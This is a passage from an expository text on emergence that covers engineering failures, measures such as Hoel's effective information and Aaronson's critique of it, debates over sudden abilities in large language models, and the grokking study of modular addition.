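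The GPS fault in the Nashville traffic test fits this pattern. A is the code that worked out a car's direction, B is the code that switched the controller on for westbound cars, and P is the requirement that every westbound car in the test has its controller on. A and B guarantee P if positions are exact. The GPS receiver, C, worked normally, but its noise made stationary cars appear to reverse, so P failed.

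Rushby asks whether such failures are "emergent or just unexpected" and answers "probably the latter", although he adds that treating them as different in kind may be useful in sufficiently complicated systems. He attributes them all to ignorance of the requirements, of what each component can do, or of how the components interact. He also sees emergence in general as a matter of ignorance, so a quality is emergent only until somebody explains it, and is then resultant.

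Rushby is right about the GPS fault, which engineers could describe in the design's own terms as soon as they noticed it. His general view is less convincing. Once we can explain a traffic jam, it no longer surprises us, but we still need to describe the wave. Rushby makes a similar point when he says that physicists can derive the behaviour of gases from statistics about molecules but still use Boyle's law, which relates pressure to volume. Some of his examples are also more like traffic jams than the GPS fault. One is network routers that become synchronised, from a paper by Jeff Mogul that mostly covers losses of performance and fairness, not outright failures. Whether a failure is unexpected depends on what the engineers knew, so an unexpected failure can still need a description at the level of the whole system.

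The two kinds of failure need different remedies. Engineers can find overlooked requirements only by searching for them, for example by working systematically through possible causes of harm. They can prevent many overlooked interactions without foreseeing each one. Strict partitioning stops one component from writing into another's memory or taking over the processor, and monitors can shut down a component that breaks the assumptions other components rely on. Neither measure blocks effects that travel through the physical world. Rushby's example is Concorde, on which debris from a burst tyre led to a ruptured fuel tank.

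Learned components make such analysis harder. To show that A and C together guarantee Q, an engineer needs to know everything that C can do. If C is a trained network, engineers usually have only test results on a sample of inputs, which may include none of the inputs on which C disturbs A and B.

### A description that predicts

Krakauer and colleagues reject surprise as a criterion, and they also reject sudden improvement. As they point out, a program may do nothing useful until somebody adds a final loop and then work perfectly, but nobody would call that emergence. Besides a coarse-graining that predicts, which they demand of every claim, they list five conditions and say that the term typically applies when at least some of them hold:

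1. Scaling: adding more components of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation that has a simpler description.
2. Criticality: the system reorganises rapidly or abruptly as some control variable changes, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation has its own description.
3. Compression: the system itself uses compressed internal representations to work more accurately or efficiently.
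4. Novel bases: the system finds a small internal "alphabet" of elements that it combines to encode regularities.
5. Generalisation: abilities that the system gained from one task help it with different tasks.

Scaling and criticality come from physics, where a scientist looks at a material from outside. Compression and novel bases concern what a system such as a brain or a neural network does internally, so test scores alone can't establish them. A system that scores well on a new task may have memorised similar examples or found a shortcut instead of generalising.

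For Krakauer and colleagues, how much evidence a claim of emergence needs depends on whether the system is knowledge-out or knowledge-in. Quartz is a knowledge-out system. It produces a voltage under pressure, though nobody designed, trained or selected its atoms to do so. Since the atoms are simple and of only two kinds, the effect must come from how they are arranged and interact. In a knowledge-in system, such as a trained network, the complexity of the behaviour may simply copy the complexity of the environment. In the extreme case, a network has an internal counterpart for every detail of its data, and no summary of the network is possible or needed. Krakauer and colleagues therefore require claims about knowledge-in systems to describe both the large-scale property and the small-scale mechanism that produces it.

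They give flocking as an example of knowledge-in emergence because evolution shaped the birds and a few variables describe the flock. They classify it this way without considering whether anyone still finds flocking surprising.

One objection is that the standard excludes most of what trained systems do. The objection arises from Krakauer and colleagues' remark that people rarely call engineered systems emergent, because somebody designed or trained them to produce a target behaviour. They add that if extensive training has "programmed" a property into a network, "we would hardly describe the behavior as emergent". If this were a strict rule, almost nothing that a network does well would count as emergent.

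A strict rule would also exclude some of their own examples, such as visual receptive fields (the patterns of light to which cells in the visual system respond) and a type of memory that retrieves a complete pattern from part of it, because both are products of evolution or learning. It is also unclear what the target of training is. Addition is a target of a language model's training only in the sense that it sometimes helps predict the next token.

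A more reasonable reading is that training raises the standard of proof. The verdict on most abilities of language models is then "not shown", and it may change as researchers find out how networks carry out particular tasks. This is a problem for anyone who has to deal with such a system now, because two models could behave identically and get different verdicts if one has a compact internal procedure and the other has many special cases. A user who sees only their answers couldn't tell which was which. The standard is also vague about how many of the five conditions must hold and how compact a description has to be.

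### Effective information

A measure for comparing how good different coarse-grainings are would help. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel explains one in *When the map is better than the territory* (2016), having applied it to emergence with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013. Calculating it requires a list of the system's possible states and, for each state, the probabilities of moving to every state at the next step.

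Imagine an experimenter who puts the system into each of its n states equally often and records what comes next. Effective information is the number of bits that the starting state gives about the next one:

EI = (entropy of the next state overall) − (average entropy of the next state once the starting state is known).

In Hoel's example, a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to state 1, 2 or 3 with a probability of one third each. From state 4, it always stays in state 4. The calculation has three steps:

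1. Overall, each of the four states is equally likely to come next. State 1, for example, has a probability of 3 × 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. The entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.
2. Someone who knows that the system started in state 1, 2 or 3 still faces three equally likely outcomes, an entropy of log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. Someone who knows that it started in state 4 faces no uncertainty. The average is 3/4 × 1.585, or about 1.19 bits.
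3. EI is therefore 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

Grouping states 1, 2 and 3 into a single state A, and renaming state 4 as B, gives a two-state description in which A always leads to A and B always leads to B. If the experimenter sets A and B equally often, the next state has an entropy of 1 bit overall and 0 bits once the starting state is known, so EI is 1 bit. Hoel calls this increase causal emergence. The two-state description makes fewer distinctions, but the ones it drops had no effect on what happened next.

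He compares the grouping to a code for a noisy telephone line. A sender who used the four states as symbols would try to send 2 bits per step and make many errors. Using only A and B, the sender would get 1 bit per step through with no errors.

EI depends heavily on the choice of grouping. If we pair state 1 with state 2 and state 3 with state 4, EI falls to about 0.08 bits. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023) gives a similar comparison for a network of on/off elements, where one grouping raises EI from 1.15 to 1.55 bits and another lowers it to 0.18.

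Grouping states can raise EI even in a system without randomness. Hoel also describes a deterministic network of six logic gates in which many different states lead to the same next state. Its EI is 2.43 bits in full detail and 3 bits under the best grouping. This is relevant to software, including trained networks with fixed weights, because it often maps many different inputs to the same output. No grouping can raise EI in a system where every state leads to a different next state.

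EI avoids two of the earlier difficulties, because it gives pure noise a score of 0, where Gershenson's measure gives it the maximum, and it doesn't depend on anybody's surprise. However, it counts a great many systems as emergent. Krakauer and colleagues observe that every engineered system has to screen off irrelevant microscopic detail, and a pocket calculator does this very well. A high EI for a coarse description is therefore evidence about which level of description is right, not about whether the behaviour came from design, training or something else.

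### Does the gain come from the system or the sums?

In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)* (2017), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that the whole effect is "a normalization issue". Hoel treats all states as equally likely in the detailed description and all groups of states as equally likely in the coarse one. These are different assumptions about how the system starts, because the groups differ in size.

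We can check this on the four-state system by using the same starting probabilities for both descriptions.

| Chance of starting in state 4 | Information from the four-state description | Information from the two-state description |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, which makes all four states equally likely | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/2, which makes A and B equally likely | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The two descriptions have equal figures in each row. Hoel's gain comes from comparing the four-state figure in the top row with the two-state figure in the bottom row. Aaronson points out that when the probabilities match, the detailed description can never do worse than the grouped one, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out its group.

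Hoel had anticipated part of this objection and replied that nature may itself push a system into its groups with regular frequencies. His later work defends the choice more directly. An experimenter testing whether a light switch controls a bulb compares "up" with "down" and weights them equally, not by the number of ways the switch's atoms could be arranged in each position.

This is a sensible way to design an experiment, and it explains why scientists intervene on switches and not on atoms. But it doesn't show that the coarse description contains information that the detailed one lacks, since both descriptions have the full bit in the bottom row of the table. A rise in EI therefore identifies a good set of variables to observe and manipulate, without establishing the extra causal power that defenders of strong emergence want.

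### Revisions of the measure

Critics have also objected that EI is only one of many measures of causation. *Emergence as the conversion of information* (2021) acknowledged this criticism and recast emergence as a conversion of information at higher scales. Hoel (2025) made a larger revision in *Causal Emergence 2.0*. He acknowledged that critics had objected to the equal weighting and that a theory of emergence shouldn't depend on it, and he replaced EI with two quantities, determinism and specificity. Determinism is high when each cause has few possible effects, and specificity is high when different causes have different effects. The new score is determinism plus specificity minus 1.

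Hoel says that gains in this score can persist even when the two descriptions use matching probabilities, and they do in the four-state system. If all four states are equally likely, the detailed description scores 0.41 and the coarse one 0.81. The score equals the information that the starting state gives about the next one, divided by log₂ of the number of states. That information is 0.81 bits in both descriptions, but it is divided by 2 in the detailed one and by 1 in the coarse one. The coarse description is more efficient, since it conveys the same information with fewer distinctions, but Aaronson could fairly call this another normalisation.

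The new score can also rise when EI stays the same. Suppose a system has two groups of four states, and from each state it moves at random to any of the four states in the same group. EI is 1 bit with or without the grouping. The new score rises from 1/3 to 1 when the states are grouped, which better matches the intuition that only the group matters.

Hoel's 2025 theory followed a single path from fine to coarse descriptions. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extended it to every possible grouping of a system's states, and credited each grouping only with what it adds to the best finer description beneath it. One five-state system has 52 possible descriptions, of which only five add anything. The one that adds the most separates the starting state, the two alternating states and the two end states, which is how a person would naturally divide the system. Jansma and Hoel also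 built systems in which exactly one coarse description contributes, so engineers can in principle choose the level at which a system is emergent.

All this is far from any realistic AI system. Jansma and Hoel assume that every transition probability is already known. Eight states allow 4,140 groupings, and they could only sample their largest networks, which had 40 states. Forty on/off units, a tiny fraction of a modern network, have about a trillion joint states. Carroll and Parola make it central to emergence that a coarse description reproduces the detailed dynamics, but Jansma and Hoel stopped requiring this. They report that checking for it did not change their results significantly, but they don't show the data.

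Two papers from 2026 take different positions on these choices. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* gives equal weight to the coarse states directly, so it keeps the assumption that Aaronson rejects. It also allows researchers to group only the causes, so they can measure how much a summary variable influences the system's full detailed state. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* treats Hoel's theory as a special case of a broader framework. It requires that the summary reproduce the dynamics and that each summary state adequately represent the detailed states it replaces.

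A rival approach looks for synergy, which is information that several parts carry together and none carries alone. Suppose a lamp is on when exactly one of two randomly set switches is up. Knowing the position of one switch gives no information about the lamp, but knowing both positions tells you whether it is on. McKenzie reports that Rosas and colleagues based a definition of causal emergence on synergy so that the definition wouldn't depend on a method of coarse-graining. To use their practical test, a researcher still has to supply a candidate summary variable. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (2026) adds correction terms to that test so that it can detect emergence the original would miss. Researchers have also measured synergy in groups of AI agents.

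### Questions to ask of any case

No single criterion covers cause, surprise and level of description together, so it helps to take a claim of emergence in steps:

1. What exactly is the behaviour, and under what conditions does it occur? "The model is emergent" is too vague to test.
2. Does one component show the behaviour on its own? If so, its source is inside that component, and interactions with the rest of the system can't be the explanation.
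3. Does a short calculation from the parts give the behaviour? If so, it is resultant, however many parts there are.
4. Once somebody has found the cause, can they state it fully in the terms of the design? If so, and nothing is gained by describing the whole separately, it is an unanticipated interaction.
5. Who was surprised, and what had they predicted beforehand? Without a record, surprise is weak evidence of anything.
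6. Did design or training reward this behaviour, or something that it helps with? The answer bears on the cause, and doesn't by itself rule emergence in or out.
7. Do a few summary variables predict what the system will do next, including in cases that nobody used to choose them? This is the main evidence that the behaviour needs its own level of description.
8. Does the verdict survive a different scoring rule, grouping or set of starting probabilities? If it doesn't, the claim has to include the choice on which it depends.

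## Sudden abilities in larger models

Researchers can forecast a language model's loss because it falls regularly with scale, so abilities that appear abruptly in larger models stand out.

The forecasts rely on scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to small training runs and extend to larger ones. Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training text or the training compute, which researchers count in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). With the amount of text fixed, a model with N parameters has a loss of roughly

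L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α,

where L∞ is a floor that no increase in size gets below, and N₀ and α come from the fit. If α were 0.1, for example, making a model ten times larger would remove about a fifth of the loss above the floor. Such loss curves hold over more than seven orders of magnitude, according to Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. Their paper is about test scores that did not follow such a curve.

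### The plots of 2022

Wei and colleagues mostly collected results that others had published. Their plots show each model as a point, with its training compute on the horizontal axis and its score on one task on the vertical axis. Most of the tasks used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved examples before the real question and the model's weights don't change.

Arithmetic was one of their clearest cases. On a test that mixed three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute. Scores began to rise at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs (13 billion parameters) for GPT-3 and about 10²³ FLOPs (68 billion parameters) for Google's LaMDA models. OpenAI had no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the scores already given for three-digit addition alone can't show whether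 the ability appeared suddenly or gradually.

Another case was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects from history to law. Models trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while the largest ones did much better. These were GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla, with 280 billion and 70 billion. Their training compute differed much less, from about 3 × 10²³ to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs. This was an early sign that the number of parameters might be the wrong measure to plot performance against.

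The practical worry was that current models' failures are a poor guide to what future models will be able to do. Even at 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM later passed at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed.

Wei and colleagues expected better data or training to lower these thresholds. They also warned that exact-match scoring, which gives credit only for a completely correct answer, could make steady improvement look sudden. On six of their tasks, the loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed flat.

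### How scoring can produce a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offers a general explanation for these sudden abilities. It argues that a model's outputs improve gradually, and that a nonlinear or discontinuous score makes the improvement look like a jump.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The whole answer is then an exact match with probability p¹⁰, which is 0.11 when p is 0.8, 0.35 when p is 0.9 and 0.60 when p is 0.95. When p is 0.5, it is about 0.001, so the model would probably get none right on a test of a few hundred questions. This means p could rise from 0.3 to 0.5, a large gain, while the model's score stayed at zero.

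The same reasoning gives a rough check on three-digit addition. If each answer consisted of three independent digits, the accuracy per digit would be the cube root of the score.

| Parameters | Sums completely correct | Implied accuracy per digit |
|---|---|---|
| 6 billion | 1% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The whole-sum score rises by about 6 points per doubling in model size in the first interval and 19 in the second, which looks like acceleration. The implied digit accuracy rises by about 19 points per doubling and then 13. The calculation is crude, because many of these sums have four digits and a missed carry can make two digits wrong, but it shows that scoring digits instead of whole sums can be enough to make the jump disappear.

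In the first of three tests of the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how far each answer was from the correct string. Quanta Magazine reports that larger models got more of the digits right, so scores rise smoothly with model size when answers get partial credit. When the researchers asked many more questions, they also found small but real success rates in models that had seemed to score zero.

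Second, Schaeffer and colleagues examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks from many contributors. Over 92% of the jumps reported there appeared under two scores, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit or none. This supports the explanation, but the percentage is the share of reported jumps that appeared under those two scores, not the share that vanished when tasks were rescored.

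Third, they created jumps on purpose in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. One kind of network compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, and its average error falls smoothly as the network grows. If a researcher instead scores the same outputs by counting the pictures whose error is below a strict cut-off, the count stays near zero and then rises sharply.

Schaeffer's statement in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric" is too strong as a claim about every case. The p¹⁰ argument applies only to long answers, but many of the tasks in the 2022 plots require only a choice among a few options. Wei and colleagues made this point before the mirage paper appeared and added that partial credit can't explain why the intermediate steps of a solution start to improve.

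A smooth score can also make a sudden gain in ability look gradual. A model that learns only that answers to sums are short strings of digits will assign more probability to the correct answer, because it assigns less to words. Its loss falls even though it still can't add. A gradual fall in loss is therefore weak evidence that the ability was growing all along.

The choice of score also depends on what someone wants to know. An engineer who relies on a model's sums needs every digit to be right, so the steep curve is the relevant one for her, but that curve isn't evidence that the model's internal workings changed abruptly.

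### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, kept the idea of a threshold but plotted scores against each model's training loss. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, and the team tested copies saved about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 were smaller or trained on less text.

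Models of different sizes fell on the same curve of score against loss, so a small model trained long enough to reach a given loss scored about as well as a large model that reached it sooner. This helps explain why Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which was trained on more text, could beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU.

On eight of the twelve test sets, scores improved steadily from the beginning. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then started to rise. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a set of Chinese exams), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

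To test the scoring explanation, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability that a model gave to the correct option. The bend in the curve remained. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. It did improve before the threshold, which might seem to favour Schaeffer and colleagues. But a model that gives each of four options a probability of 1/4, whatever the question, scores

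(1 − 1/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75,

and no model beat 0.75 before the threshold. The early improvement came from becoming less confident in wrong answers, which takes no knowledge of history or law.

This is good evidence that some jumps are more than an effect of scoring, but 2.2 isn't a universal constant. Loss depends on the training text and on how the software divides text into tokens, so a loss of 2.2 in one family of models can't be compared with 2.2 in another. The threshold also marks when scores start to rise but doesn't explain why. Du and colleagues suggest that the four test sets are harder, and that a model may learn the patterns they require only after it has learned easier ones.

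### Learning from the examples in the prompt

Another explanation is that large models get better at one general skill, in-context learning, rather than gaining many separate abilities. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how Lu and colleagues tested this explanation on 22 tasks, using the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon model families. Without examples in the prompts, the models did only marginally better than guessing on all but two tasks: a test of Hindu knowledge, which relies on memory, and a test of grammar in nonsense words.

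Lu and colleagues also considered instruction tuning, fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions. They concluded that it improves performance generally but doesn't produce genuine reasoning. If they are right, developers have less reason to fear that a larger model will unexpectedly acquire an unrelated ability, since most of the surprising abilities would have a common source.

The experiment separates what a model can do unaided from what it can do with examples, but small models still lack the abilities that need examples. The explanation therefore leaves open why in-context learning improves with scale. Removing the examples also removes information about how to answer, so a model might identify the correct option but lose the mark because it replies with a sentence where the grader expects a letter.

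Du and colleagues found evidence against the simplest explanation, that in-context learning appears at some scale and causes the scores to rise. They used few-shot prompts for both MMLU and RACE, a multiple-choice test about passages of text. Scores on RACE improved from the beginning, while scores on MMLU stayed flat until the threshold. The difficulty of the questions must matter too, or at least the amount of knowledge they require.

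### Success and failure among identical models

The plots so far usually show one training run at each model size, because developers rarely train the same large model twice, given the cost. This is a weakness because two runs can give different results just because of the random seed, the number from which software generates the starting weights and the order of the data.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds at each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results split into two clusters, with few models in between. Some models had learned a method that extended to longer sums and others had not.

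Random variation between training runs can look like a sudden jump in ability. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs 0%, and that the chance of success rises from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% over five model sizes. The average score climbs steadily from 9% to 81%. But a researcher with one run per size might see scores of 0%, 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, and report a threshold at the fourth size. With other random seeds, the threshold could appear at a different size.

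Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their real data. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average rose more smoothly. The fraction of runs that scored above 20% also grew gradually over most of the range. The longer sums did require a minimum size, as single-layer models never managed them and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so a plot of single runs would put the threshold too high.

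The runs still fell into two groups when the team measured the loss on the hardest token in each sum, which changes continuously, so exact-match scoring did not create the clusters. In GPT-3's three-digit addition, by contrast, gradual improvement in the digits is enough to explain the rise.

Repeating the experiment with full-sized models would have cost too much, so the team used two existing models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, the smaller model scored close to 0% in most runs. At 10%, one cluster of runs stayed near 0% and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs did about as well as guessing or better. The larger model reached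 that level in every run at 10%.

The models in the failed cluster scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they were not producing valid answers to multiple-choice questions at all. The clusters therefore differed mostly in the ability to answer in the required form, and only some of the successful models had recovered knowledge beyond that. The two clusters also appeared in the loss on the correct answers, but the ordinary training loss showed a single smooth group. These results come from partly rebuilt models, so they are indirect evidence about what would happen if a developer trained a frontier model 80 times.

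More direct evidence comes from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released many saved copies from each training run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned it, but all ten models with 160 million parameters did, as did all ten with 410 million. The models that learned it did so at different points in training, with larger ones learning it earlier on average.

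Baherwani and colleagues counted the task as learned when the correct token became the model's most probable output, a strict cut-off of the kind that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise. But the probability of the correct token also jumped between consecutive saved copies of the model. The team traced the change to how the model directs attention to earlier tokens. When they copied attention patterns from just after the jump into the copy from just before it, most of the ability appeared early. This is evidence of an internal change of the kind that circuit researchers try to describe in detail.

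### Forecasting a jump from weaker models

If a jump is unpredictable only because small models all score zero, a better measurement of the small models might make it predictable. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, obtained one by fine-tuning. A model that does no better than guessing on few-shot prompts may score well after training on several thousand examples of the task. With fewer examples, it has to be a better model to begin with. The team measured how the point at which scores start to rise, which they expressed as a training loss E, moved with the number of fine-tuning examples D, and fitted

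E(D) = k(log D)^α + C.

Extending the curve down to the few examples in a few-shot prompt then gave a forecast for models that nobody has fine-tuned.

The researchers fitted the formula to saved copies of a model with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four test sets, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true value of E. They then discarded the better copies to test how far ahead the method could forecast. It could predict the rise using models with 4.3 times less compute on MMLU and 3.9 times less on GSM8K, but only 2.3 and 1.9 times less on two other tests of language and common sense.

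The team also forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve a hard set of programming problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. The largest LLaMA 2 model had 70 billion, so nobody could test the forecast.

A factor of four is little warning, because a developer may increase compute by more than that from one model to the next. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) does much better on one benchmark by leaving the models' weights alone and making the questions easier by degrees. The model is shown part of a correct solution, or a solution with some of its words hidden, or a stronger model influences each token. Small models that score near zero without hints improve smoothly as the hints get stronger, and strengthening a hint has much the same effect as using a larger model.

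That regularity lets the team fit one formula to scale and hints together:

accuracy = L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃).

Here C is the logarithm of the model's compute or size, H is the strength of the hint, L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Another term keeps the forecast from falling below a minimum score. After fitting the formula to small models at every level of hint, they set H to zero and C to the large model's value.

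One experiment used Delphi, a series of open models that differ only in scale. It forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs from models trained with at most 10²⁰. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%, while an ordinary scaling law fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks tested, the median error was 4.3 points with hints and 21 without.

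The large Delphi model already existed, so this was a check against known results rather than an advance prediction. The best forecast also needed a stronger model with access to the solutions, a setup that won't be available for tasks that no current model can do. Random variation between runs mattered here too. The average error on Delphi was 3.3 points with several seeds at most scales, and 10.2 points with only the original seeds.

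Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, examines when an ability appears within a single training run. He trained 30 very small models on an artificial language, changing only the seed. They learned to continue repeated sequences after 5,650 to 7,400 steps. In each run, an internal pattern that the ability depends on appeared first, typically 975 steps earlier. Howe fixed a rule based on this delay, then applied it to 20 new runs in two new set-ups. The ability appeared within the forecast interval in 19 of them. The training loss could rank the runs just as well, but gave only about 50 steps of warning.

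Howe also reports that his rule gave ten false alarms in an artificial language where the early pattern was useful for its own sake. The pattern appeared in all ten models that he had prevented from acquiring the ability. He removed the false alarms by also requiring an early change in behaviour. The delay more than doubled when he halved the learning rate, which sets how large a change each training step makes, so he replaced the fixed delay with a proportion of the time elapsed. The study is a single-author preprint on tiny models, and the method works only for abilities whose precursor is already known.

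### Plots without published sizes

The 2022 plots were possible because OpenAI, Google and DeepMind had published the size and training compute of their models. Many developers have since stopped publishing these figures, and a model cannot be placed on the horizontal axis without one of them. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for instance, places GPT-4 at the far end of the scaling trend but notes that its architectural details remain undisclosed.

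Outsiders can still plot the scores of such models against their release dates, but they can't attribute a jump between two releases to scale, because newer models also differ from older ones in their data, fine-tuning and surrounding software. Training loss is also hard to use because developers would have to publish it, and it would be comparable only among models trained on the same text, divided into the same tokens. Du and colleagues suggest measuring every model's loss on one public text, with a correction for vocabulary. This requires the probabilities each model assigns to the text's tokens, which many companies don't provide.

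Open models are a partial substitute. Pythia and Delphi offer models of known sizes trained on known data, with several seeds for some sizes. Van Adrichem and colleagues name the scarcity of such series as the main limitation of their study. Of the five families they used, only Delphi was built as a series on one training recipe. Its largest model was trained with 10²³ FLOPs, about a twenty-fifth of what Google had used to train PaLM by 2022. Outsiders can therefore study how jumps happen, but only the developers of the largest commercial models can plot those models' performance against scale.

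### What a surviving jump shows

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents both original positions, that larger models gain abilities suddenly and that the jumps are a mirage created by scoring. The evidence now suggests that the answer depends on the task. Partial credit removes most or all of the jump on tasks with long answers in which every token must be right, such as GPT-3's arithmetic. On MMLU and C-Eval, a bend in the curve remains when researchers score the probability of the correct option. Snell and colleagues confirmed this for MMLU in a different family of models and found the same on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The split between successful and failed runs in long addition and the leap within a Pythia training run also remain. The evidence for GSM8K is less clear, because Du and colleagues did not rescore it and the results with hints suggest that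 models which all score near zero already differ in a regular way.

If a jump remains after rescoring, strict grading can't fully explain it, but the cause may still be something other than size. The larger model may have reached a lower loss that a smaller one could have reached with more text, or it may have been a lucky training run. A jump also doesn't show which part of the task the smaller models couldn't do. In the Qwen2.5 experiment, they mainly lacked the habit of giving a valid answer, whereas a plot labelled "MMLU" would have suggested that they lacked knowledge of law and medicine.

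The shape of a curve also can't show whether an ability meets Krakauer and colleagues' standard. An average over many questions can rise gradually while the model abruptly acquires individual skills, one after another. To find out whether an ability meets the standard, researchers have to follow a single network through training and look at what changes inside it when the ability appears.

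## Structures that form inside a network during training

Each training step changes a network's weights only slightly, but behaviour can still change abruptly because some parts of a network are useful only in combination. Suppose two weights, u and v, affect the output only through their product, and training lowers the loss ½(1 − uv)², which is smallest when the product is 1. Each step then changes u in proportion to v, and v in proportion to u. If both start at 0.001 and the learning rate is 0.1, the product is still below 1% of its target after 48 steps. It passes 10% at step 61 and 90% at step 83. The rule is the same at every step, but progress is slow at first because changing one weight has little effect while the other is close to zero.

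Real networks have far more parts than this, so the most detailed evidence about what forms inside them comes from small ones.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens in between. They trained networks on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113 as hours on a clock do at 12, so 100 + 50 gives 37 (150 − 113).

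The experiment used a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, whose heads move information from one token's position to another's, and layers that process each position separately. This one had a single layer of each kind and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Its accuracy on those pairs quickly reached 100%, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until it had gone through the training data about 10,000 times, then rose to nearly 100%.

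The trained network adds by rotation. It treats each number as an angle, and each unit turns the angle by w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Since 113 units make exactly k full turns, 150 and 37 are the same angle, and the network needs no separate step for subtracting 113. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The input weights turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
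2. The middle layers combine these to get the angle of the sum, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching formula for the sine.
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights calculate cos(w(a + b − c)), which equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc). The correct answer scores 1, the maximum.
4. The network adds the scores from five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gives the answer with the highest total.

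With only one frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one. When the sum is 100 + 50, the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998 at k = 14, and the correct answer, 37, scores 1. If all five frequencies have equal weight, 45 scores about 1.4 in total and 37 scores 5.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the calculation. When they removed all but the five key frequencies from the output, the loss fell by 70%. When they removed the sines and cosines of those five frequencies from the activity that feeds into the output weights, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 produced by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

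They then applied similar deletions to copies of the network saved throughout training. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain, so it falls as the rotation method improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network comes to rely on rotation for sums it had memorised.

| Phase | Passes through the data | What the measurements show |
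|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, without help from the key frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall, while ordinary training and test loss stay flat |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly, and the weights shrink sharply |

The rotation circuit formed before accuracy on new sums jumped. Until that jump, the memorised solution still contributed to every answer. Training included weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at each step. Rotation solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay gradually removed the memorised solution. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never generalised.

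Exact-match scoring accounts for some jumps in larger models, but it can't fully explain this one, because the test loss also dropped suddenly, and loss reflects partial progress. The new measurements couldn't have been used to foresee the jump in a first run, because calculating them requires knowing which five frequencies the finished network will use. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the jump will happen.

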